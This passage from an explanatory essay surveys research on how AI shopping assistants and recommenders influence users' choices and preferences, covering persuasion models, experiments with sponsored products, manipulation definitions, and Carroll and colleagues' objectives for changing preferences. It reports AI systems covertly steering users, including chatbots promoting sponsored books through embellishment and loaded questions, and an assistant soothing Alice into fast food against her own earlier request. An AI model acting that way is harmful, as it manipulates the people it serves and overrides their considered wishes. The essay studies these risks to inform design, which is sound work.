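Suppose Ruth gains 1 point from a suitable item and loses 1 point from an unsuitable one, which is why she needs to be 50% sure before buying. With full information, she would gain 30 points. With the shop's advice, she gains 30 − 30 = 0, the same as with no advice. She could do better by insisting on being 75% sure. The shop's best reply would then be to recommend the 30 suitable items and only 10 others, leaving her 20 points ahead. But she would have to refuse an item with a 60% chance of suiting her, even though buying it would gain her points on average.

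Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the shop can't conceal or distort the result of a test after seeing it, and that the buyer knows how the shop designed the test. Real shoppers seldom know this much about how an assistant works, so a shop may have more power over them than it has in the model.

However, a high share of unsuitable recommendations can arise without any persuasion. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) applies the same mathematics to a recommender designed only to serve its users but which measures their tastes imperfectly. If 30% of users prefer niche films, some patterns of error would lead it to recommend those films to as many as 60% of users. If the errors affect both groups symmetrically, the share can't exceed 30%.

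Experiments with real shoppers show how strong selective advice can be. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a large catalogue. They randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored" and varied how the shop promoted them:

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| Placed near the top of search results | 22% |
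| Shown first by a chatbot, with neutral descriptions | 27% |
| Recommended by a chatbot instructed to persuade | 61% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% |
| Recommended by a chatbot instructed to persuade subtly | 41% |

The strongest predictors of choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them. Outright false claims were rare, but embellishment was common. The researchers did not vary these tactics separately, so they can't be sure which ones caused the effect. The small difference the labels made could be due to chance.

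Only 22% of the people advised by the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, and the group was about as willing as other participants to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. That willingness fell by about 5 percentage points once they learned which books were sponsored, so most of those who had wanted their book still did. A user's later satisfaction is weak evidence that an assistant served her well, as it is with viewers whose tastes a feed has changed.

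### Which facts, in what order, and who chooses

One answer is balanced disclosure, and the best evidence for it comes from medicine. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that help people choose between treatments when no option is best for everyone. *Journey through the Decades*, a review of rectal cancer treatment, describes international standards that require balanced information about the options and a way for patients to clarify what matters to them. *The Meaning of Screening* summarises a 2024 review of 209 trials with more than 107,000 participants. In those trials, the aids raised people's knowledge by 12 points on a 100-point scale and made them nearly twice as likely to judge risks accurately. People were also more likely to choose in line with their values when the aid included exercises for clarifying them. The review found no evidence that the aids increased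 anxiety or regret.

A shopping assistant has a harder job than health professionals who prepare decision aids. They can work in advance on a choice between a few known treatments, while the assistant improvises for each user from thousands of products. Listing an equal number of good and bad points is not enough. If the assistant told Ruth that coat A is light but comes in dull colours, and that coat B is sturdy but heavy, the advice would look balanced, but she would still buy the coat that leaks because the advice doesn't mention the leak.

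A better rule is to start with the facts most likely to improve the user's choice. By this standard, the review was worth 0.36 points to Ruth, and the colours were worth nothing if she didn't care about them. But it is unclear how to apply the rule to turmeric, which the woman couldn't value until she tasted it.

A comparison can also mislead even when every fact in it is correct. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) warns that an assistant can rank the best product first and still lead a shopper to switch to a worse one displayed beside it.

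The order of the facts matters to people, though it would not matter to a perfect Bayesian reasoner who read all of them. *Consumers distort information to support their preferences* (Phys.org, 2006) reports research, co-written by the marketing scholar Margaret Meloy, in which early good news about a product created a tentative preference for it. People then interpreted later information in its favour and sometimes chose the inferior product. If Ruth hears first that coat A is light and cheap, she may give too little weight to the review. An assistant could present the facts about both coats side by side, but it would still have to put one fact at the top.

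The user could direct the search herself. Ariely (2000), in *Controlling the Information Flow*, tested how much control shoppers should have over the information they see. People with more control made choices that better matched their preferences, remembered more and felt more confident. But managing the information took mental effort, which sometimes left people less able to use what they found. The findings suggest that user control suits a shopper who already knows the subject better than one who is still learning the basics.

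User control is also limited because a user can't ask about a feature she has never heard of. In the sweater study, the researchers chose the ten features, and participants chose whether to see examples, read an explanation or move on. As a compromise, an assistant could likewise name the features that matter and let the user decide which to explore, though whoever draws up the list would still have a good deal of power.

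*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) shows how a single question can steer a user to the wrong product even when she answers truthfully. Suppose two pairs of headphones have equal battery life, but one is more comfortable and the other is better in a third respect. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A user who cares most about the third feature truthfully answers "comfort", and the assistant recommends the more comfortable pair, which is the wrong one for her. In 40 simulated cases, instructing a model to ask questions of this kind raised the share of sponsored products chosen from 40% to 70%. A milder instruction, which mentioned the platform's interest but told the model to stay helpful, changed no choices.

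Salvi and colleagues suggest separating the system that recommends products from the company's commercial aims, and letting independent auditors inspect the system's instructions. They did not test either measure. Separation would remove the motive for a question like the one about headphones, but an honest assistant would still have to decide which of the 77 clothing features in CoShop to mention first. That choice may affect which preferences a shopper forms if she does not have them yet.

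## Three people who come to love jazz: which changes of preference are legitimate

Even an honest shopping assistant can affect which preferences its user forms, so designers need some way to tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. *The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays by the AI researcher Nora Ammann, judges a change by how it came about, not by what the person ends up preferring. Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz:

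- **Daniel** fell asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something valuable. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to love the music.
- **Elsa** joins a cult that venerates jazz. The cult uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make its members love the music, and eventually she does.
- **Finley** has no particular feelings about jazz until a recommender shows them a lot of videos about its joys. A few weeks later they are obsessed, reading books about jazz and going to concerts.

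All three end up with the same preference, but most people would say something went wrong in Elsa's case and not in Daniel's, whatever they think of jazz.

### Ammann's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. People's values are malleable. They change over a lifetime, and they are often uncertain or unfinished.
2. Some of these changes are legitimate and others are not.
3. AI systems can affect how people's values change, and their power to do so is growing.

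Ammann concludes that designers must make sure their systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

One reader of the essays disputed that values are malleable, arguing that people's basic preferences are the ones they would never want to lose, so any preference that changes must be a derived one. On this view, Daniel has only learned where to find something he already valued, like the woman who discovered turmeric. The reader conceded that real people are rarely this coherent. Even if the objection is right, the cult still changed one of Elsa's preferences in a way that most people would reject, so we still need to ask which changes are legitimate.

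Ammann takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes an institution's procedures. The result of a change in preference is difficult to judge directly because the change also alters the standards a person judges by. Daniel would have found a life full of jazz concerts dull before the change, but would miss the concerts afterwards.

The proposed test asks how far the person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it:

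| | Did they direct the process? | Could they have stopped or altered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel | Yes | Yes, at any point |
| Elsa | At most the first few meetings | Hardly, once the cult's methods took effect |
| Finley | No, they watched what the feed showed them | Probably, though compulsive viewing may have made it harder |

Ammann treats legitimacy as a matter of degree and places Finley between the other two. How much control Finley had is debatable. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* challenges the common view that people have little control over such systems, citing evidence about targeted advertising and how people control their attention.

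The requirement to direct the process also seems too strict. If Finley had first heard jazz through a neighbour's wall, few people would object to the change, even though Finley would have directed it no more than in the original case. Ruth's love of birdwatching began similarly, with a film about owls that she had not looked for. Finley's case seems troubling because a company built the recommender mainly to make money, which Ammann also counts against it.

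Another reader questioned the requirement that a person be able to stop the process. Someone crossing a hanging bridge might be hurt if she stopped halfway, so she could sensibly agree to a process she can't interrupt. The reader suggested such a change is acceptable if both the person's present self and a wiser, better-informed self would approve. Ammann found this example somewhat persuasive but doubted that there is a single wiser self to consult. Ammann also accepted that the test rules out some good changes, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button.

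Ammann calls the test a starting point and plans to try it on parenting and education. These cases will be difficult because young children direct little of their schooling and usually can't leave it.

### Causing the wrong changes and preventing the right ones

A recommender can cause an illegitimate change of preference by making users fit its predictions, a danger Russell pointed out. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, notes that a film service may be able to do this just by recommending the same kind of film again and again, because people tend to like things more after repeated exposure. Finley's feed may have predicted a love of jazz that Finley developed only after a few weeks of its recommendations.

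Preventing a legitimate change can also be a harm, though a less obvious one. Ammann argues that a society would restrict people's freedom if it kept them from pursuits that might change them, even if it left their existing preferences alone. The essays also draw on John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should keep some room to change their minds.

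To explain how a system might prevent such changes, Ammann adapts the idea of "value collapse" from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen:

1. What people value guides what they notice.
2. A metric or an explicit list of values draws a sharper line around what counts.
3. People then pay less attention to anything outside that line.
4. They seldom discover that the list left something out.

School grades, for example, can draw attention away from curiosity. Ammann expects AI systems to strengthen this effect because they pursue explicit criteria more thoroughly than people do. A manager who reads job applications may come across an unusual candidate and rethink what the job requires. A system that screens applications by the firm's existing criteria would reject that candidate before the manager saw the application.

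A recommender could hold Daniel back in the same way. Suppose he finishes 20% of the jazz recordings he starts and 80% of the pop songs. A feed that ranks music by how likely he is to finish it will give him pop, even though he is trying to learn to like jazz. The method that turned Finley into a jazz fan would work against Daniel, unless he could tell the feed what he was trying to do.

Villiger describes another opportunity that a system might take away, the chance to form a preference by committing to an option. Sometimes neither of two options is better, but they differ so much that the choice still matters, as with becoming a doctor or a philosopher. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, Villiger argues that a person can then commit to one option and so give herself a new reason to prefer it. Her past choices can't show whether she already had a preference or created one by committing.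 If an assistant assumed she already had one, it might present the choice as settled when it was still hers to make.

### What the person would want with full information

Some philosophers have tried to define what is good for a person by what she would want if she knew enough. In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive vivid reflection on all the relevant facts and logic, a process he named "cognitive psychotherapy".

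However, a fully informed person has different needs from the actual person. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She should look up the showing times, but her fully informed self already knows them and wouldn't want to look them up. In 1986 Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what the informed self would want the actual person to want.

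Railton's definition gives an awkward result in the jazz cases. If jazz would enrich Elsa's life, her informed self would want her to love it, just as Daniel's informed self would want him to. The definition assesses what people end up wanting, so it gives no reason to object to the cult's methods unless they also harmed her. It works better for mistakes about facts, such as Ruth's preference for a raincoat before she learned that it might leak.

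There may also be no single answer to what a fully informed person would want. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that people can take in the same facts in different forms, such as words or pictures, and may form different desires as a result. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. The post co-written by crazy88 summarises four of Sobel's objections:

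- **Too many voices:** a person's outlook changes over time, so she has a different informed self at each moment, and these selves may disagree.
- **Distorted memories:** a person can judge some lives only by living them, and living one can bias her view of the next. Her informed self might therefore live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from such a different point of view may be nothing like living it.
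- **Insanity:** recovering all those memories might drive the informed self mad.
- **Contempt:** after experiencing perfection, the informed self might decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

The problem of distorted memories arises even in the jazz example. To compare his possible lives, Daniel's informed self would have to know what a concert is like both for someone who loves jazz and for someone who finds it boring.

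Connie Rosati published two further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Rosati argues that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self needs empathy to understand how this makes them feel. If the woman has no empathy, her informed self's advice may mean nothing to her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it just because an imaginary chocolate lover would.

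Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. To appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity, the adviser would have to change so completely between them that it would have no personality of its own from which to choose.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows the idea to be puzzling but not impossible. Both objections also assume that the adviser knows everything, so an account based on what the person is capable of knowing might avoid them. *Against utilitarianism*, a reconstruction of Sobel's argument, similarly finds that his argument depends on an informed judge who never makes a mistake. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) offers a qualified defence of these theories.

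Designers of AI systems may not need a philosopher's definition of what is good for someone. As the post co-written by crazy88 points out, such a definition has to be right in every case, while an AI system needs only a reasonably accurate way of finding out what is good for the person. The post suggests simulating several versions of a person, who would vote and trade with one another. No single version would have to be a perfect judge, but designers would have to decide which versions get a vote, and the version of Elsa that the cult produced would vote for jazz if they included her.

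### Approval afterwards

A simpler criterion is whether the person approves of the change afterwards. It fails in Elsa's case, because she may well be the most enthusiastic of the three. A manipulator who succeeds completely also wins the victim's approval, as in Bob's case.

One improvement is to ask the person again after they learn how the change happened. Daniel would learn nothing new, while Elsa might be horrified to learn about the drugs. Finley might not mind that a company had profited from their new interest.

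Salvi and colleagues' experiment with e-books came close to such a test. Most shoppers who had wanted their book still did after learning about the sponsorship, but we can't tell from this whether the books suited them or they had become attached to a poor choice. And if the cult had taught Elsa that drugs are a good way to learn to love jazz, learning the truth wouldn't trouble her.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests also asking users beforehand, for example about how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month. Elsa's answers from before she joined the cult would be harder for the cult to influence, although people can't always foresee changes they will later be glad of.

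### Absence of manipulation

A change might instead count as legitimate if nobody manipulated the person. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them.

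In a related article, they imagine a martini lover who shouldn't drink. Her friends might openly parade martinis in front of her. This is temptation, not manipulation, because she knows what they are doing and can take it into account. Other friends might secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. This is manipulation, even though it leads her to a choice she herself considers better.

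The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar count it as manipulation to change someone's behaviour by undermining her power to decide, for example by preying on her emotions or biases, even if it is done openly. Many of these weaknesses remain even when people know about them, so a gambler who knows why a casino has no clocks may still lose track of time.

Klenk argues in *Rethinking Manipulation* that an influence is manipulative if the aim of showing the person good reasons does not explain why the influencer chose that method.

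Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition. They identify four features that definitions may include:

| Feature | Elsa's cult | Finley's recommender |
|---|---|---|
| **Incentive:** the influencer gains from changing the person | Yes | Yes, if jazz fans watch more videos |
| **Intent:** the influence is part of a plan to reach a goal | Yes | Unclear |
| **Covertness:** the person is unaware of the influence | Probably, for some of its methods | Partly, since Finley knows that the feed selects videos but not how |
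| **Harm:** the person would have been better off without it | Very likely, because of the drugs and the loss of freedom | Disputed |

"Intent" here means only that the system behaves as though it were planning how to achieve its objective; it need not have a mind. Each feature is hard to establish. Asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes, and judging harm requires a baseline, as it did for the recommenders with a penalty.

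Carroll and colleagues also argue that not all intentional influence is manipulation. A tutoring system that chooses the order of maths exercises would be useless if it didn't change what students believe. Its students may also have asked for that influence.

Under both definitions, the cult manipulates Elsa if it hides its methods. If it explained them and still overpowered her judgment, Benn and Lazar could still call this manipulation, but Susser and colleagues would have to call it coercion or something else.

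They differ more about Finley. For Susser and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the recommender exploited a weakness without Finley's knowledge. Benn and Lazar doubt that addictive platforms are much more manipulative than video games. They worry more about small effects on each person that add up across a population, as in an election. By Klenk's test, the recommender looks manipulative if it chose the videos only because they would hold Finley's attention. But the test would also apply to a feed that kept Finley amused with cat videos, so it may be too broad.

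### Poor options and unknown experiences

Preferences can change in a troubling way even when nobody manipulates anyone. In the 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference "adaptive" if a lack of options shaped it without the person noticing, and distinguishes this from deliberately learning to want what one can have.

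Suppose a woman lives in a town with no live music and gradually loses interest in concerts. She is content, and nobody has deceived her. Her preference passes two of the tests, later approval and the absence of manipulation, although she might have loved concerts if there had been any. Similarly, the tastes of the simulated users in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 experiment drifted towards whatever they expected to get. Finley's love of jazz could also be partly adaptive if the feed offered little else.

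One way to find out is to offer more options and see whether the preference lasts. This can give the wrong answer, because a taste that began as an adaptation may have become a habit, and the woman may now be too settled to try a concert.

In other cases, no amount of information would tell a person what she is choosing. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if only having it can teach someone what it is like, and it also changes what she values. Paul's best-known example is having a child. A woman deciding whether to have one can't know how much she would value being a parent, and becoming one may change her other values too, so she can't work out which choice has the higher expected value.

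Villiger asks whether AI could provide the missing information by learning from people who have already had children. He assumes an ideal system that draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist, so his doubts don't depend on the weaknesses of today's models. He finds several obstacles:

- **No common scale:** a number for how much other people value parenthood has no meaning until someone relates their scale to hers. A temperature of 50 degrees is similarly uninformative without knowing the scale. Converting between two unknown scales takes two shared reference points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and no such points seem to exist for personal value.
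- **Other people's values:** a system could count how many baby videos the woman watches, but it would still need a general rule, such as that people who watch more of them value parenthood more. The rule comes from other people's experience. Rules drawn only from her own past can't be about parenthood, which she has never experienced.
- **No rule for weighing the two selves:** even a perfect forecast of how her values would change wouldn't tell her how much her present and future preferences should count.

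Villiger also considers a "digital twin", a language model trained on her personal data and then altered to represent her as a parent. She would be talking to something that only simulates having had a child. He sees no reason this would help her more than talking to a real parent who used to be like her.

Villiger's conclusion is about whether AI can make such a choice rational by the standard of expected value. A system could still give her useful facts about sleep, money and other parents' regrets, as long as it didn't present them as an answer.

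Daniel faces a milder version of the problem, because he can't know what loving jazz is like until he loves it. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes people like him as aspiring, meaning that they vaguely sense that something is valuable and work towards appreciating it fully. On Ammann's reading, Paul treats transformative experiences as outside rational choice, while Callard argues that aspiration is a rational way to acquire new values.

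Part of the difference may be that Daniel can proceed in small steps, deciding after each concert whether to go to another. Being able to stop partly makes up for what he couldn't know in advance. Parents can't stop as he can, so having a child does poorly on one half of Ammann's test, even when they chose it freely and after much thought. The test therefore needs an exception for people who knowingly choose something irreversible.

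### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The law draws a narrower line. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, when all of these conditions hold:

- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
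- They lead people to take decisions that they would not otherwise have taken.
- They cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It too applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

As Ammann describes them, none of the three cases meets these conditions. Neither Daniel nor Elsa's cult used an AI system, so the cult's methods fall under other laws. The ban might apply if the cult used a deceptive chatbot to recruit her and she came to serious harm. Finley's recommender is an AI system, but loving jazz is not a significant harm, and suggesting videos that someone may like is not in itself a manipulative technique.

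The ban covers distorted decisions and the harm they cause, not changes of preference as such, so a recommender could change the musical tastes of millions of people without breaking it.

### What a system could observe

A music service would see all three people play more and more jazz. It might be able to pick out Finley, whose listening began with recommendations. But Elsa might search for jazz herself because the cult told her to, so her record could look just like Daniel's. Other evidence would help with some of the criteria:

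| Criterion | What a system could observe | What it could not observe |
|---|---|---|
| The person directed the change and could stop | Searches, stated aims, and whether people use the controls | Pressure from outside the service, or whether someone felt able to stop |
| She would want it with full information | How her choices change after she reads accurate facts | What she would want after experiences she has never had |
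| She approves afterwards | Her answers before the change, after it, and after learning its cause | Whether the change itself produced her approval |
| Nobody manipulated her | What the system's training rewards, and how it behaves in tests where influence brings no gain | How well she understood the influence, or whether someone else manipulated her |
| She did not merely adapt to poor options | Whether the preference lasts when she has more to choose from | What she would want if she had always had those options |

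Some of this evidence is available only to the company. Finley can't inspect what the recommender is rewarded for during training, and an outside auditor could do so only with access to the system.

Designers can also build in some of the conditions for a legitimate change without detecting whether one has occurred. They could let Daniel ask for jazz even though he keeps skipping it. They could tell Finley why the jazz videos appear, provide a way to turn them off, and check that the feed then stops showing them.

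## Alice's diet: whose preferences count when they change

An assistant often has to act before anyone can tell whether a user's preferences changed legitimately. Carroll and colleagues begin their 2024 paper with Alice, a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

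If the assistant orders the food, it overrides Alice's first request, which she made because she expected to be tempted, but if it refuses, it acts against what she wants now. Her first request expressed a meta-preference, which is a preference about which of her later wishes should count.

In a second version of the story, developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she made her first request.

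More information would not settle either case. In the off-switch game, the machine could wait for an answer because the person's preferences were fixed. Alice's changed, so even complete information about what she wanted then and what she wants now may not determine which preference her assistant should serve.

### One person with several reward functions

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a system acts step by step, and a single reward function scores each step. The dynamic version has five parts:

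- the possible situations, *s*
- the person's possible states of mind, θ
- the system's possible actions, *a*
- a rule that gives the chance of each next situation and state of mind, given the current ones and the action
- a separate reward function, *R*<sub>θ</sub>, for each state of mind

θ never changes in an assistance game, but here it can change through events or the system's own actions. Each state of mind also comes with a score for every action, including actions the system takes while the person is in a different state of mind. Alice can therefore have a view today about what the assistant should do on an evening when she craves a burger.

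A state of mind includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods for learning rewards can't reliably separate them. Ideally, a change of belief would not count as a change of reward. If Alice asks for fast food because a new test shows that she has recovered, the only preference that has changed is one that depended on her beliefs about her health, and few people would want the assistant to refuse. The case is harder if she asks for fast food without having learned anything new.

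Suppose the assistant is planning ten dinners. Left to herself, Alice would worry about her health for the first five and then relax. The assistant can soothe her, which makes her relaxed from the next dinner onward, or keep encouraging her, which makes the worry last. If it orders nothing, she cooks for herself. Each dinner is worth:

| | To worried Alice | To relaxed Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy dinner | 4 | −4 |
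| Fast food | −10 | 8 |
| No order | 0 | 0 |

The best plan for worried Alice is ten healthy dinners, worth 40 points, while the best plan for relaxed Alice is ten fast-food dinners, worth 80. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no single plan is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. Preferences can change without causing ambiguity. For example, if both Alices prefer the cheaper of two identical salads, the assistant can buy that one.

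A single reward function that takes Alice's state of mind as an input could score healthy food well when she is worried and fast food well when she is relaxed. This would remove the ambiguity only by assuming that her preferences at each moment are the right ones for judging that moment, which is only one of several possible rules.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count:

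| Objective | What the system maximises | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The total score, with each step scored by the person's preferences at that step | She is the one living through that moment | The system can gain by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The total score by her preferences at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Her earlier preferences count for nothing, so the system can gain by changing them |
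| Initial reward | The total score by her preferences at the start | The system seems to have no reason to change her | It can lock her in, and can still change her |
| Natural-shift reward | The total score by the preferences she would have had at each step without the system | It allows for changes that would have happened anyway | It gives up on helping her do better than that, and can still change her |
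| Constrained real-time reward | The real-time total, using only plans that leave her preferences on their natural course | It rules out influence | It rules out good influence too, and may leave little the system can do |
| Myopic reward | The score of the current step alone, by her current preferences | A system that ignores the future has no reason to shape it | It can still influence her for an immediate gain, as with clickbait |
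| Privileged reward | The total score by one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | It works well if they are right | They have to choose the set, and serving it can still change her |
| Unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) | No total; every possible self must find the plan at least as good as inaction, and no other such plan may be better for one self without being worse for another | The system's existence harms no possible self | Inaction may be the only plan that qualifies |

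Several of these objectives resemble existing methods. Recommenders trained on clicks come close to real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished replies resembles final reward, because a reply can sway the rater before she judges it. Carroll and colleagues' earlier penalty for preference shifts used a form of natural-shift reward. Proposals to serve what a fully informed person would want are examples of privileged reward.

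For Alice, the objectives lead to these plans:

| Objective | Dinners | Does the assistant soothe her? | Total by that objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 1 healthy, then 9 fast food | Yes, at the first dinner | 76 |
| Final | 10 fast food | It makes no difference | 80 |
| Initial | 10 healthy | It makes no difference | 40 |
| Natural-shift | 5 healthy, then 5 fast food | It makes no difference | 60 |
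| Constrained real-time | 5 healthy, then 5 fast food | No, the constraint forbids it | 60 |
| ParetoUD | None | No | – |

Real-time reward reproduces the second version of Alice's story. Under final reward, the assistant orders fast food even during the first five dinners, while Alice is still worried and wants it to refuse. A myopic assistant gives her whatever she wants each evening and gains nothing by soothing her. Under privileged reward, the assistant's behavior depends on which version of Alice's preferences the designers choose.

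Alice first asked the assistant to refuse fast food later, when she would want it. Serving five healthy dinners and then five of fast food disregards that request, though it may look like a sensible compromise. Under both natural-shift and constrained real-time reward, worried Alice's opinion of the last five dinners does not count.

Real-time reward can even favour a plan that every version of the person opposes. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the original self gives each step 5 points if left alone and 0 if influenced. The altered self gives 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone, and leaving the person alone for all ten steps earns 50 points. But influencing the person for nine steps and stopping at the last earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, because the altered self gives higher scores to everything and the total counts both selves' points equally.

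### Derek, the would-be poet

Even an AI system that uses a person's initial preferences can have a reason to change her. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

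An assistant that maximises Derek's initial preferences keeps encouraging him to write. Living as a writer changes his preferences until he no longer wants that life. From then on, he scores every step at −10, but the assistant ignores these scores. Its objective does not reward changing his preferences, yet every plan that is optimal under that objective changes them.

Natural-shift reward has the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had left him alone. Under final reward, the best plan is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop, so that his ambition returns in time for him to approve of the poetry. Under real-time reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, the assistant leaves him alone.

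People can disagree about whether the assistant wrongs Derek. He said he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and many people respect artists who make that choice. Carroll and colleagues object to making someone constantly unhappy only to satisfy a goal he no longer has. The objection is strongest if Derek asks to stop and the assistant carries on.

### Lock-in

The more familiar danger of serving initial preferences is lock-in. If a system began serving Bob after he had become a conspiracy theorist, and he later recovered by chance, the plan that best satisfied his initial preferences would be to make him a conspiracy theorist again. Asking him regularly what he wants might not help, because a person who is locked in may ask for more of the same.

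Carroll and colleagues also imagine lock-in in a cooking game, where a robot helps a player who enjoys delivering soups but not onions. Each onion she delivers moves her preferences halfway towards onions. If she could easily raise the team's score by carrying an onion on her way back across the kitchen, a robot that serves her initial preferences would have a reason to block her, in case she starts to enjoy it. A robot that maximizes real-time reward may instead block the plates until she starts delivering onions, because each soup needs three onions and she would have more chances to enjoy herself if she liked delivering them.

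Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study lock-in across a whole population whose members all have personal assistants. They represent a person's values as a point in space. Another point, which moves over time, represents the values that work best in her social environment. At each step:

1. She moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the values that work best.
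2. The assistant pulls her a fraction α of the way towards its record of her values.
3. The record moves a fraction λ of the way towards the values she holds now.

Suppose the environment moves a steady distance *v* at each step, and leave out the influence of friends and random exploration. Once everything moves at the same speed, the record trails the person by *v*/λ, so the assistant keeps pulling her back towards her past. Their equations then give

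distance behind the environment = (*v*/*w*) × (1 + α/λ)

Without an assistant, the distance is *v*/*w*. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.05, the assistant makes it five times as large. If the assistant updates its record faster, with a λ of 0.8, the distance is only 1.25 times *v*/*w*.

In this model, people use an assistant more when its record matches their values, whether or not those values still serve them well. A person can therefore go on trusting her assistant after both her values and its record of them have stopped suiting her circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as people's values change. The model contains no data from real users. It also assumes that people do better when their values fit their environment, although the researchers accept that resisting social change is sometimes right. Fast updating would not solve Alice's problem either, because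 the assistant would soon lose its record of why she had asked it to refuse.

### A veto for every possible self

ParetoUD avoids choosing between the selves by giving each of them a veto, but it still allows the assistant to influence the user. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher would disagree about which career is better, but every possible Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. The assistant also doesn't need to compare one self's points with another's.

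In Alice's case, the veto rules out every mixture of dinners, so the assistant has no plan it can follow. Seven healthy dinners and three of fast food, for example, are worth 28 − 30 = −2 to worried Alice and −28 + 24 = −4 to relaxed Alice, so both reject them. But the result depends on small details. If relaxed Alice lost only 2 points per healthy dinner instead of 4, eight healthy dinners and two of fast food would be worth 12 to worried Alice and 0 to relaxed Alice, and neither would veto the plan.

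The veto also assumes that inaction is a neutral point of comparison, which may not be true for Alice. If the assistant does nothing when she asks for fast food, it has in effect carried out her first request. Suppose too that she is housebound and depends on the assistant for every meal, so that both Alices score an evening without an order at −20. Ten such evenings are worth −200, while ten fast-food dinners are worth −100 to worried Alice, so even she must count the fast food as an improvement over inaction. As a person becomes more dependent on a system, inaction becomes worse for her and the veto protects her less.

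For some systems, it is also unclear what would count as inaction. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They argue that if nobody can say what inaction means for a system, its designers should be especially careful about its influence.

*Constructive Alignment* argues that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real cases, which makes it trivial as a guide. It also argues that leaving people alone can be the wrong standard when their existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. For a teaching system, the right comparison might be a human tutor.

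Its alternative is to let the system pursue a person's well-being within limits. Besides capping how far her preferences may move, the proposal would:

- limit conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper commitments
- limit how much she would regret the result, judging by her preferences at the end
- prevent factual errors that shape her preferences from growing on average
- keep more of her options open when the system is less sure what she wants

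The limit on factual errors would stop the assistant from soothing Alice with false claims about her health. The limit on regret would not protect her by itself, because Alice would have no regrets if the soothing worked. The proposal leaves the size of each limit to later work, and most of the disagreement about Alice would return when those sizes are set.

### Weighting past, present and future selves

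Philosophers have studied the same problem in decisions that people make for themselves. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. To value an outcome, she takes a weighted average of how those selves value it:

value = weight₁ × value to self₁ + weight₂ × value to self₂ + …

The weights add up to 1. For matters of fact, Pettigrew thinks Alice should rely only on her present beliefs, because they should already include whatever she learned in the past. Her present values do not include her past ones in this way.

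If Alice gives her worried self a weight of 60%, a healthy dinner is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 points and fast food is worth −2.8, so the assistant should refuse to order fast food. If the weight is 40%, the healthy dinner is worth −0.8 and fast food is worth 0.8, so the assistant should order the fast food. The method makes the disagreement precise, but the answer depends almost entirely on the weights.

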